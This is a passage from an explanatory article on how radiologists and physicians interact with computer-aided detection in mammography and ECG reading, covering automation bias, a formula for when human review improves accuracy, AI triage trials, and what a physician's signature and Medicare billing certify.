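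For cancers diagnosed within a year, overall sensitivity changed little, from 63.2% without CAD to 62.0% with it. When the software had marked the cancer, sensitivity was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. When it had left a visible lesion unmarked, sensitivity fell from 37.4% to 30.1%, so readers found about a fifth fewer of these cancers with CAD than without it. The pattern was similar for cancers diagnosed in the second year. Taplin thought the radiologists might have been deferring to the software, and commented that "it is hard to ignore the technology".

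The earlier British trial also compared readers with themselves. Taylor, Champness and colleagues had 50 film readers each judge 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without CAD. The team found that CAD had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity, and an obvious explanation was that the readers had ignored the marks.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) checked that explanation in *CAD in mammography* by going back to 2,889 of the paper forms on which readers had drawn what they saw. They analyzed the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. An expert had identified 82 signs of malignancy in these mammograms, and the software had correctly marked 48.

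With CAD, readers rated the correctly marked signs as suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often and the other 34 signs 3.7 points less often. Weighted by the number of signs, the average change is −0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The readers had responded to the marks, but the trial's headline figure combined the gains with the losses.

The forms also showed that 13.5% of the "correct" recalls of these women were for a feature other than the cancer. A recall rate for women with cancer therefore overstates how often readers saw the cancer. Such recalls may explain why, in the 2004 experiment, a few readers without CAD recalled two of the women whose cancers were probably invisible.

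### Help for weaker readers, harm to stronger ones

Povyakalo and colleagues looked for a second pair of opposite effects in the same trial, this time between readers. They scored each reader's ability without CAD as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that a reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used regression to estimate the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without CAD, and took the difference.

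Sensitivity rose by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) and fell by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating readers on the 15 difficult cancers (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

The two results differ greatly in size, but together they barely change the average. The gain covers 1,980 readings and amounts to about 32 extra recalls, while the loss covers 90 readings and amounts to about 13 fewer. The net gain is about 19 recalls across the trial's 3,000 readings of cancers.

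Good readers can lose more when a mark is missing because they find more cancers unaided. Without CAD, the six best readers recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the other 44 recalled 29%, so a fall of 14.5 points would eliminate the six's advantage. Such a loss need not conflict with the mammogram-grading experiment of Dratsch and colleagues, in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than others did.

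The researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the effect changed sign, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. They also picked the six best readers by their scores without CAD. Some of the six probably scored well partly by luck, and such readers tend to do worse in their next session, with or without CAD. The researchers thought this effect was small, because ability and sensitivity were only weakly related across readers. The 2008 analysis reduced this problem by scoring readers on both sessions together, and it still found a loss among the top 10% to 20% of readers. Since both analyses use the same trial, harm to the best readers is plausible but unconfirmed.

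### Does reading first solve the problem?

The usual remedy is to have the radiologist read the mammogram before seeing the marks. If the radiologist has already found the cancer, the lack of a mark should make no difference.

But the readers in the 2004 experiment, like those in the trial, were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the CAD output. They had the marked printout beside them and recorded only a final decision, so nothing held them to their first opinion. Telling readers to look at the films first evidently does not ensure that they keep that opinion after seeing the marks.

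Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, directly tested the order of reading at the University of Warwick. The participants were two groups of 20 people from the university's volunteer pool, about 19 years old on average, who were not radiologists but had learned to spot cancers in a short training session. Each person saw 1,000 mammogram images per condition, 100 of which had a cancer pasted in. The software's box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these, was in the wrong place in 20 and was absent in 20.

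In one experiment, the box appeared either with the image (automatic) or only if the participant asked for it after giving an answer (interactive). In the interactive condition, participants asked for it on 34% of images. They missed more cancers than in the automatic condition (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

The other experiment is closer to the FDA's routine. In its confirm condition, participants always answered first, then saw the box and answered again. They missed 21% of the cancers in this condition and 29% in the automatic one, with no clear change in false alarms. The improvement came from images with the box in the wrong place. For cancers with no box, the order of reading made no detectable difference. Participants missed more of the correctly boxed cancers when the box came second (11%) than when it came first (6%), perhaps because they were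 sticking to their first answer.

Kunar recommends the confirm order as the default in clinics, but the results give it little support for errors of omission. When the reader and the software have both overlooked a cancer, the second look adds no new information, and Kunar's participants spent only about half a second on it.

Readers may also search less carefully on their first pass if they know CAD marks will follow. Kunar cites a 2019 eye-tracking study in which people who expected CAD marks afterwards covered less of the image on their first pass than people who expected none. She argues that her results count against this "safety net" effect, but neither of her experiments had a condition without CAD, so they can't show how carefully the same people would have searched without it.

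The Warwick participants gave their first answer in about 1.25 seconds, far less time than a radiologist spends on a mammogram. The pasted cancers were also easy to recognize once a person looked at them. The experiments can therefore show failures to look in the right place, but not hesitation over an ambiguous shadow, which probably matters more for trained readers.

### Warning readers that the software can be wrong

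In 2023 the same laboratory published three experiments on warnings, each with 40 untrained participants. In each experiment, half read a message about the benefits of CAD and half read one about its drawbacks.

A mildly worded sentence about missed cancers had no effect. A blunt message told participants that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them. When half of the images contained cancers, this message reduced both misses and false alarms in cases where the box was in the wrong place. When only a tenth did, it still reduced false alarms but not misses. No warning in any of the three experiments helped participants find cancers that had no box.

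The comparison group in the blunt version was told to use the boxes, which may explain some of the difference. People told to ignore the boxes were still influenced by them. Warnings seem to help people distrust a mark they can see, but an unmarked image is harder to distrust because nothing on it reminds the reader that the software has assessed it.

### Keeping to the order in a busy clinic

*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a scoping review, says that radiologists generally check the marks after making their own interpretation. It does not report how often radiologists with long worklists turn the marks on early. With the 1998 system, radiologists turned the marks on themselves.

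Software could enforce the order by withholding the marks until the radiologist has recorded a decision. Its log would also record which decisions changed afterwards and in which direction. But the software couldn't ensure that the first reading was careful. A radiologist could enter a hasty "normal" just to see the marks, and it would be logged as a first reading.

A Dutch group led by Rianne Hupse built a CAD system that keeps each mark hidden until the reader queries that spot. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports that radiologists detected malignant masses more accurately with this system than with ordinary prompts. Because readers must notice a spot before querying it, the system helps them judge suspicious spots but can't point out ones they have overlooked, which was the original purpose of CAD.

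### Is confirmation a check only if it is independent?

The argument for reading a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks applies equally to ECGs. Its proponents start from the premise that physicians confirm computer readings to catch the machine's errors. This is hard to dispute, since a physician who confirms a correct reading changes nothing.

On this argument, whether a physician catches the computer's errors depends on the physician's accuracy in the cases the computer gets wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. In the 2004 experiment, readers without CAD recalled 68% of all the cancers but only 46% of those CAD did not mark.

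Seeing the machine's output first makes a physician more likely to repeat its errors. Taplin's radiologists were more likely to miss lesions the computer had not marked, and residents in the Tsai trial adopted the computer's wrong ECG readings about twice as often as they made the same mistakes unaided. So the more a physician's judgment depends on the machine's, the fewer of its errors the physician will catch.

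Readers using CAD still recalled 21% of the cancers it did not mark, so a physician's confirmation still provides a weak check even when it is not independent of the computer.

Hiding the output also removes only one source of shared error. In the British trial, the less discriminating readers missed about 25% of the cancers without CAD, and the software failed to mark about 32%. If their failures were unrelated, about 8% of the cancers would escape both. But the cancers that were hard for people were also hard for the software. Allowing for that, using the easier and difficult groups separately, raises the figure to about 14%, before any reader has seen a mark. (The trial's figures for the software vary slightly between tables, which doesn't change the picture.)

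The main objection is that readers who ignore the computer to stay independent also lose its help, which can be real. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked 16 of the 31 interval cancers. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports that single readers using CAD dismissed correct marks on 16 of 201 cancers, more often when the cancer was subtle.

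*Screening mammograms* (2006), an American study of 21,349 mammograms, allows a rough comparison of the cancers found because of the marks and those that might be missed because of them. Radiologists found 105 cancers on their own, and the marks led them to eight more. The software had failed to mark 27 of the 113. If misplaced reassurance made readers miss a fifth of those 27, as Taplin's readers did with unmarked lesions, the loss would be about five cancers and the net gain would shrink from eight to about three. The study could not have detected such a loss, because it counted only what the marks added.

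The objection is a good reason not to ignore the computer's marks, but it isn't a reason to look at them before making a judgment. A reader can decide alone, record the decision, and then use the marks. If the marks can then only add findings, the reader can't lose a cancer already found, but there will be more false recalls. That rule doesn't help with a cancer missed because the first search was less careful, so the reader also has to search as if no marks were coming.

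ECG overreading has no such first step, so a false "sinus rhythm" can reassure the physician in much the same way as an unmarked mammogram. A hospital could hide the computer's statement until the physician had entered a reading, but it would lose much of the time the printout saves. Hiding the statement on only a random sample of tracings would lose far less time, and it would show how often the hospital's physicians catch an error when they have not seen the computer's answer.

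## What the human reading adds to the machine's

A physician who reviews a computer reading can correct an error, but can also replace a right reading with a wrong one. The correction rate covers only the corrections. Review makes the final reports more accurate only if physicians remove more errors than they introduce, which depends on three quantities:

- *e* is the share of the machine's readings that are wrong.
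- *c* is the correction rate for those wrong readings.
- *s* is the share of the machine's right readings that the physician spoils.

After review, some readings are wrong because the physician left the machine's error in place, and others because the physician introduced a new one:

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Without review, the error is simply e. Review therefore reduces error only if

ec > (1 − e)s

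### Errors removed and errors introduced

In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, the computer was wrong in 9% of readings (e = 0.09), and physicians corrected 53% of those errors (c = 0.53). Of 1,000 such readings, 90 would be wrong and physicians would correct about 48, leaving an error rate of 4.2% if they changed no correct readings. If they also wrongly changed about 48 of the 910 correct readings, or 5.2%, the error rate would return to 9%.

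As the software improves, fewer physician mistakes are enough to cancel the benefit of overreading. Suppose a better program is wrong only 1% of the time and physicians correct half of its errors. Of 1,000 readings, 10 are wrong and physicians correct five, so the final error rate is 0.5% if they introduce no errors of their own. If they also change five of the 990 correct readings to wrong ones, about one in 200, the error rate returns to 1%.

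The same calculation can be applied to parts of the Swedish data. This table assumes that physicians corrected 53% of the errors for each rhythm, since the researchers did not report separate correction rates.

| Readings | Wrong (e) | Final error if s is 0 | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Swedish readings of fibrillation or flutter | 9% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| Atrial flutter only | 34% | 15.9% | 27% |
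| Atrial fibrillation only | 7% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Hypothetical better program | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A physician who wrongly changed 5% of correct readings would make the fibrillation readings slightly worse and the flutter readings much better. An average over both would hide this difference. The difference is the basic argument for selective review, in which physicians check only the readings most likely to be wrong.

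The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but they usually aren't. If rejecting a correct reading of atrial fibrillation is twice as harmful as accepting an incorrect one, the break-even s for the Swedish readings falls from 5.2% to 2.6%.

The Swedish researchers could not tell how often physicians rejected a correct computer reading, because they checked the notes only of patients whose tracings the software had misread. They would have had to check the notes of the other 899 patients as well. About 47 wrong rejections among those patients would have cancelled the benefit of the physicians' corrections. Most field studies have the same gap because they start from a list of the computer's errors.

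The 2019 comparison of the ECG programs Cardiologs and Veritas allows a rough estimate. Physicians corrected about 61 of the roughly 99 tracings that Veritas had misread, but accuracy across all 500 tracings rose only from 80% to 90%, a gain of about 49. They must therefore have spoiled about 12 of the 401 right readings, or 3%. (Rounding in the published percentages puts the figure anywhere from about 2% to 4%.)

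Review was clearly worthwhile there, because the software was wrong on a fifth of the tracings. If the same physicians reviewed a program that was wrong 1% of the time, and corrected and introduced errors at the same rates, they would raise the error rate to more than 3%. The increase would probably be smaller, since the 500 tracings were unusually hard and physicians should introduce fewer errors on easy ones.

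The residents in the Tsai trial did much worse. Their accuracy with the printout implies that they corrected 48% of the computer's errors (c) and changed 32% of its correct readings to wrong ones (s). At those rates, their review would improve on the software only if it was wrong more than 40% of the time. The residents themselves were still more accurate with the printout than without it. The trial overstates s, because a resident who listed only some of a tracing's findings lost accuracy without contradicting the computer.

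### "Normal" tracings in the emergency department

A computer statement of "normal ECG" is a good candidate for skipping review because e is low. Emergency physicians also have a practical reason to want to skip it, since each tracing interrupts their work with another patient. According to *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG* (Deutsch, Poroksy et al., 2023), the American Heart Association recommends that a clinician check the ECG of every adult with chest pain within ten minutes of arrival. The clinician is looking for an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack that has a characteristic ECG pattern and requires urgent reopening of a blocked artery.

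Three groups of researchers have checked ECGs that GE's 12SL software classified as normal at triage. The other two are Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, and Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage*.

| Study | "Normal" ECGs | Cardiologist disagreed | Urgent consequences |
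|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 | 13 | 1 patient who needed a bed immediately, according to one of two reviewers |
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 | 74 | No STEMI or other acute coronary syndrome |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | 14 | 3 patients whose emergency care changed |

Deutsch and colleagues included "otherwise normal" computer interpretations, such as a slow but otherwise normal rhythm, along with plain "normal" ones. Together these made up about 40% of their department's triage ECGs, so a physician who could wait to read them until seeing the patient would avoid many interruptions.

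The three patients in the Canadian study made up 0.29% of the total, or about one in 350. Two went urgently to the catheterization laboratory, where cardiologists reopen blocked arteries. The third went to the resuscitation area and had coronary artery imaging the next day.

In that study, the emergency physicians disagreed with the computer on 23 tracings and the cardiologists on 14. If the cardiologists were always right, the emergency physicians' review made the readings more accurate only if they caught at least 12 of the computer's 14 errors. If they had caught 11, they would also have wrongly changed 12 normal readings.

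In *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG. Wait for troponin?*, Jesse McLaren, an associate editor of Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, objects to the assumption that the cardiologists were right and argues that the test should be what happened to the patient. One patient in the Canadian study was a 68-year-old woman with chest pain whose ECG both the computer and a cardiologist called normal. The emergency physician had noted ST elevation in several leads, and the patient's final diagnosis was STEMI. The emergency physician's reading counts as an error if the cardiologist's is the standard, but judged by the diagnosis, it was the only one of the three that caught an abnormality.

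McLaren and three colleagues also studied 394 heart attack patients whom emergency departments had sent for urgent treatment of a blocked artery, as McLaren reports in *Four patients with chest pain and ‘normal’ ECG*. The computer had called the first ECG normal or otherwise normal in 16 of them (4.1%). Emergency physicians recognized the problem in real time in six of the 16, and those six reached the catheterization laboratory in about 80 minutes on average, compared with 238 minutes for the other ten.

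These results are consistent with the reassuring ones. About 4% of the heart attacks in one set of patients began with a "normal" tracing, but a far smaller share of "normal" tracings came from patients with heart attacks. Relias Media's *Computer interpreted ECGs sometimes miss acute coronary occlusion* reports that the heart attacks with "normal" tracings came from two departments over seven years, or a little more than one per department per year. Physicians caught fewer than half of them.

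The true number is higher, because the study left out patients who had blocked arteries but whom hospitals had not treated as emergencies. Each catch also spared a patient up to two and a half hours with a blocked artery. But a physician might read thousands of normal tracings for each catch, and how much time that takes is disputed. Ken Grauer, another of the blog's editors, thinks a trained physician needs less than five seconds to recognize most of these heart attacks. Interrupting the physician takes up more time than those five seconds, though.

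None of the three research groups tracked what happened to patients after a hospital stopped the immediate review. In Deutsch and colleagues' study, an emergency physician still saw every tracing as it was recorded. Nobody followed the patients after they left, so a heart attack diagnosed elsewhere a week later would not have been counted.

An overreading cardiologist doesn't always catch the computer's errors. In one of McLaren's cases, the computer and the cardiologist both called two successive tracings normal, although the patient had a completely blocked artery at the front of the heart.

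Newer software could improve on both. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* (2025) covers 42 patients with blocked arteries for whom an older program had called at least one ECG normal. An AI program identified a heart attack on the first tracing of 34 of them (81%). Dr. Smith had already recognized a heart attack on a tracing from every patient, so the set is easier than a real stream of patients. Every patient also had a blocked artery, so the study can't show how often the program would raise false alarms. In an earlier validation that the paper cites, the program found 66% of such heart attacks, twice as many as the standard STEMI criteria at the same specificity.

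### The cardiologist's later review

Most hospital overreading happens after the emergency physician has acted, so its value depends on how often the cardiologist disagrees about something that still matters. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* compares senior emergency physicians' and cardiologists' readings of 905 ECGs. The emergency physician's interpretation was similar to that of the cardiologist, or of an expert who settled disagreements, for 78% of the ECGs. The emergency physicians judged the urgency correctly for 82%.

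The later reading could have changed the urgency for up to 18% of the tracings. It probably changed treatment much less often, because the emergency physician could also use the patient's symptoms, blood tests and repeat ECGs, and some patients had already gone home.

*Interpretations of and management actions following electrocardiograms in symptomatic patients* shows that disagreements become fewer when researchers ask what the physician should have done differently. An expert panel reviewed 300 ECGs recorded by 14 general practitioners. It disagreed with 16.2% of the readings it could assess and with 11.7% of the actions, or about 35 of them. The panel would have immediately sent only two patients to a specialist when the practitioner had not. One of them had a normal ECG, so that disagreement was about the symptoms rather than the tracing.

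At Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues found that physicians removed terms related to ischaemia from reports 7,290 times and added them 869 times. If those changes were mostly right, the reviewers mainly removed false alarms rather than finding what the software had missed. A hospital that reviewed only abnormal statements would keep all the removals and lose only the additions that physicians made to normal reports.

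### Letting software choose what a physician sees

van de Leur, van Sleuwen and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks*, assessed a plan of that kind at a hospital in Utrecht. Cardiologists or cardiology residents there overread every ECG from the non-cardiology departments within 24 hours. Under the plan, an AI program would sort the tracings into four levels of urgency, physicians would stop overreading those it called normal, and the acute ones would go to a cardiologist at once.

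The program classified 529 of 1,013 ECGs (52%) as normal. Cardiologists changed the care of 34 of those 529 patients, but van de Leur and colleagues attributed the changes to symptoms, history or other questions and concluded that the program had missed no ECG that required a change in care. One of the 34 had an acute coronary syndrome but no clear sign of it on the ECG.

Even with no misses in 529 tracings, the true miss rate could be about one in 180. The physicians never saw the program's answer, so the study can't show how they would have used it. An emergency physician who knew that the program had classified a tracing as normal might have been slower to ask for a cardiologist. Only 27% of the tracings the program classified as acute were acute according to the final diagnosis.

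The case for letting software read alone is stronger for long recordings, because people tire of them. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 14,606 patients who had worn a portable ECG device for two weeks on average. In ordinary practice, technicians had reviewed each recording with the help of older software and chosen which episodes to report to a physician. The researchers ran a new AI program on the same recordings without any technician. Panels of cardiologists then judged a sample of 5,235 episodes without knowing the source of each one.

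| | AI alone | Technicians with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a missed critical arrhythmia, per 1,000 | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| Sensitivity for critical arrhythmias | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |

Critical arrhythmias included atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds and pauses in the heartbeat of at least 3.5 seconds. The study's figures leave out arrhythmias that both methods missed, and the program's manufacturer employed some of the researchers, but the gap in missed arrhythmias is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to reverse it.

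The study compared a good program alone with people correcting a worse one, so it doesn't show what a technician would add to the new program. Under the researchers' proposal, physicians would still confirm the episodes the AI selected.

A physician who confirms only the episodes the AI flags can reject a false alarm but never sees an arrhythmia the AI missed, so the 3.2 misses per 1,000 would remain. About 71% of the AI's critical findings were real, but for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, only 27% were. A physician who rejects three of every four such alarms could get used to dismissing them, as radiologists did with CAD marks, and reject a real one.

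Some clinics already let software discard alerts before a clinician sees them. Implanted heart monitors send many false alerts, and *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* describes how Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI removes those it classifies as false. The software makes the final decision on each discarded alert, but only about whether a person should look at it.

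### What the MASAI trial tested

The best evidence on replacing some human reading comes from mammography. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, AI software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as older CAD did.

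| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers than the control group. If each control-group examination was read twice, a 44% cut leaves 1.12 readings per examination, so nearly nine in ten examinations in the AI group had only one human reader.

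Gommers and colleagues' main question was whether AI support led to more interval cancers over two years. Before the trial, they had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its goal.

Lund University reported the same ratio as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89), large (38 compared with 48) or of an aggressive subtype (43 compared with 59), but these counts are even smaller, and chance could easily explain each difference.

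The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is less impressive than it looks. Based on the sensitivities and the numbers of interval cancers, radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years.

Some of the other 65 or so were probably slow-growing cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found at a later screen, and finding them earlier may still help. Others may never have caused harm. According to Lund University, the additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for carcinoma in situ, whereas older CAD had mainly increased detection of carcinoma in situ.

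MASAI had a much better result than older CAD did in US practice. Because the trial introduced the risk scores, the marks and the smaller number of readers together, it can't show which of them produced the extra detections.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. The trial measured what a second radiologist adds on examinations that the software rated low-risk, and it detected no benefit. It did not test what the first radiologist adds.

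### Fewer human readers

PRAIM, a German study that Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, covers more women but has a weaker design, because the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. It followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. The software labelled some examinations normal and warned radiologists when they read an examination as normal that it had scored as highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they did not recall more women with AI.

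Radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use AI, so they may have used it more on some kinds of examination than others. The researchers adjusted for this, but only randomization removes the problem. PRAIM is evidence that AI support can help radiologists. It doesn't show that a screening programme could manage with fewer of them, because two radiologists still read every examination.

A British trial called EDITH should come closer to answering that question. It tests at 30 sites whether software can replace the second human reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun and that nearly 700,000 women will receive invitations. The trial will take about three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening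 trial*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

One proposal is for no person to read most mammograms. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. If AI had read them first and passed only the high-risk ones to a radiologist, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. With six cancers found per 1,000 women, that is one missed cancer for about every 6,200 women screened.

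This is a simulation on old examinations, and it can be wrong in both directions. It counts only cancers that radiologists had found, so it leaves out any they had overlooked that the software might have caught. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining 30% as well as they had before, when those examinations were mixed with many normal ones.

That assumption is doubtful. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists reread 758 Swedish screening mammograms without being told that half came from women with cancer. They recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of the healthy women, compared with 61% and 2% for the original radiologists in ordinary screening. Readers who keep seeing cancers apparently lower their threshold for recall, so sending them only high-risk examinations would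 change both c and s.

Six weeks later they read the same mammograms again with the output of a commercial AI program. The researchers also recorded what the program would have flagged on its own.

| Who decided | Women with cancer recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 232 | 6 | 153 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 307 | 124 | 196 |
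| Study radiologists with AI | 284 | 53 | 148 |
| AI alone | 261 | 15 | 133 |

If all errors count equally, the AI alone did best, and adding the radiologists' judgment increased the errors from 133 to 148. But the radiologists and AI together found 23 more cancers than the AI alone, with 38 more false recalls. Most people would accept that exchange, since a missed cancer is much worse than an unneeded recall.

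In a screening clinic where five in every 1,000 women have cancer, the same changes would mean 0.3 more cancers found and about 100 more false recalls per 1,000 women, which is much harder to accept. This estimate is too pessimistic, because radiologists would recall far fewer healthy women where cancer is rare. Even so, the value of the human reading depends heavily on how common cancer is among the examinations people read.

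The AI output also moved the radiologists towards the program's balance of misses and false alarms. With the output, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. Radiologists who read the same cases twice without AI would also change some of their readings in both directions, and the researchers had no such comparison.

### Everything, a selection, or nothing

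The argument for reviewing every reading is that physicians can see things software can't, above all the patient. Review is also the only routine source of information about the software's errors. If nobody reads the tracings that a program labels normal, a hospital won't notice when an update or a new group of patients makes the program less accurate.

However, the review that hospitals pay for is often much weaker than the ideal. Physicians who see the computer's answer first tend to repeat its errors, so c is lower than their skill would suggest. They may also change a correct reading to a wrong one. Reviewing the 98% or 99% of tracings called normal that really are normal takes time from other patients, and nobody has measured the errors that those interruptions cause.

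Selective review puts the physician's time where e is high. The evidence for it is fairly good in screening mammography, where MASAI supports using one radiologist instead of two for low-risk examinations, but thinner for ECGs. Delaying the review of a "normal" tracing until the physician sees the patient looks safe for nearly everyone, but the Canadian figure of one changed decision in 350 is still a concern because the change may be the reopening of an artery. The delay also matters more in departments where patients wait hours to be seen than in those where they wait 20 minutes.

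The main weakness of selective review is that nobody sees the errors in the readings physicians don't review. A threshold chosen on one hospital's patients may be wrong for another's. Hospitals would also need to weigh misses against workload when setting the threshold, because the formula doesn't settle that tradeoff.

The argument for no review follows from the formula. If the software is so good that physicians would spoil more readings than they corrected, their review makes patients worse off. The fact that the reviewer is a doctor is not enough reason to reject this argument, and the software is already much better than technicians at spotting arrhythmias in two-week recordings.

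But we can't know that review does harm without a reliable figure for s, and the estimates here range from 3% to 32% and come from hard tracings and from residents. The studies of mammography without a human reader are simulations, so they can't show how patients fare when no radiologist looks. They also mostly compare the software with people who worked without it or who had seen its answer. They seldom compare it with people who read independently and then settled disagreements, which is the form of review most likely to help.

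A hospital could measure e, c and s for its own software and staff without waiting for a trial. It could use the same blinded rereading that would help explain the fall in edits at Cedars-Sinai, as long as the sample also included edited reports and readings that nobody had reviewed. Where errors are rare, the hospital would have to sample for several years or pool its results with other hospitals. At an error rate of 0.3%, for example, 1,000 "normal" tracings would contain about three errors, too few to estimate c.

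## What the physician's signature certifies

Nobody who opens a patient's record can tell how much the physician's review added. A report that a cardiologist studied for a minute and one that the same cardiologist approved at a glance end with the same name. The signature could mean any of four things:

- "I looked": the physician had the tracing or mammogram in view before signing.
- "I reached this reading myself": the physician would have written the same thing without the software.
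- "I found no reason to disagree": the physician compared the software's answer with the tracing or image and saw nothing against it.
- "I accept the consequences": the physician will answer for the report if it turns out to be wrong.

A physician's signature gives the patient two opinions only if it means "I reached this reading myself," and physicians can be honestly mistaken about that. Few of the residents who adopted the computer's wrong readings in the Tsai trial can have thought they were copying. If the signature means "I found no reason to disagree," its value depends on how carefully the physician looked, since someone who glanced for a second could truthfully say the same. If it means "I accept the consequences," a physician can sign sincerely without having looked at anything, because it is a promise about the future.

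The next physician to read the record needs to know whether the signature means that the cardiologist examined the tracing. Suppose software prints "atrial fibrillation" on 1,000 tracings and is wrong on 90. If a cardiologist examines them all, corrects 72% of the errors and spoils no correct readings, about 25 of the 935 reports that still say "atrial fibrillation" are wrong, or 2.7%. The error rate is 6% if the cardiologist examines only half of the tracings and 9% if the cardiologist signs without looking, but these reports are marked "confirmed" in all three cases.

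### What Medicare pays for

Under *Electrocardiographic Services*, a Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) rule in force since 2004, Medicare covers "the review and interpretation of EKGs [ECGs] only by a physician". Medicare covers computer analysis of ECGs under the same conditions as other ECG services.

For emergency patients, CMS distinguishes a "review" of an ECG from an "interpretation and report". A physician who writes only "EKG-normal" in the chart has done a review, which the payment for the emergency visit covers. To earn a separate fee, the physician must write a complete report like one a specialist would prepare. It should address the findings, the relevant clinical issues and, when available, earlier results.

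Payment depends on what the physician writes. An emergency physician who studies a tracing and reaches an independent conclusion, but writes only two words, may be paid only for a review. ECG software prints much of what a full report might contain. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *X-Ray EKG FAQ* lists the possible elements of a report as rhythm, rate, axis (the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity), intervals, abnormal wave segments and comparison with earlier tracings. A physician who signs the printout unchanged therefore has a document that looks more like an interpretation than the two-word note does. CMS's instructions on emergency ECGs do not address whether the software's words count toward an interpretation. The relevant clinical issues are the part of a report most likely to need a physician, because the software has no information about why the patient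 came in.

Medicare expects the physician to look at the film or tracing. ACEP's *CMS Final Rule on X-Ray/EKG Interpretations* reproduces the agency's replies to comments on its payment policy for services from 1996 onward. One radiologist complained that a nurse or medical student often made the first reading of an emergency X-ray and that no staff emergency physician ever saw the film. The agency answered that a physician could not write an interpretation without having personally viewed the X-ray. This answer concerned X-rays, but the same policy covers ECGs.

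The policy is also supposed to pay for the reading that guided treatment. The claims manual illustrates this with a chest X-ray. An emergency physician looks at the film on 1 January, treats the patient and sends them home, and a radiologist's report is dated 3 January. What happens next depends on the bills:

- If only the radiologist bills, Medicare pays without checking whether the report helped the patient.
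- If the emergency physician has already billed for a written interpretation, Medicare rejects the radiologist's claim and treats the later report as quality control for the hospital.
- If the radiologist also found a suspicious area in the lung that the emergency physician had missed, Medicare pays both.

The radiologist may have done the same work in the first two cases. Likewise, an overreading cardiologist's late report can count as patient care or quality control, depending on whether another physician billed for the reading. When both physicians bill, Medicare will generally pay the later reader for changing a diagnosis but not for confirming one. Confirmation is by far the more common result, and under this approach it counts as a hospital operating cost.

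The agency advised hospitals that Medicare might regard the late reading, their "official interpretation", as "for quality control and liability purposes only", a service to the hospital rather than to a patient. A signature on such a reading would come close to meaning only that the physician accepts the consequences.

### Who may sign a mammogram

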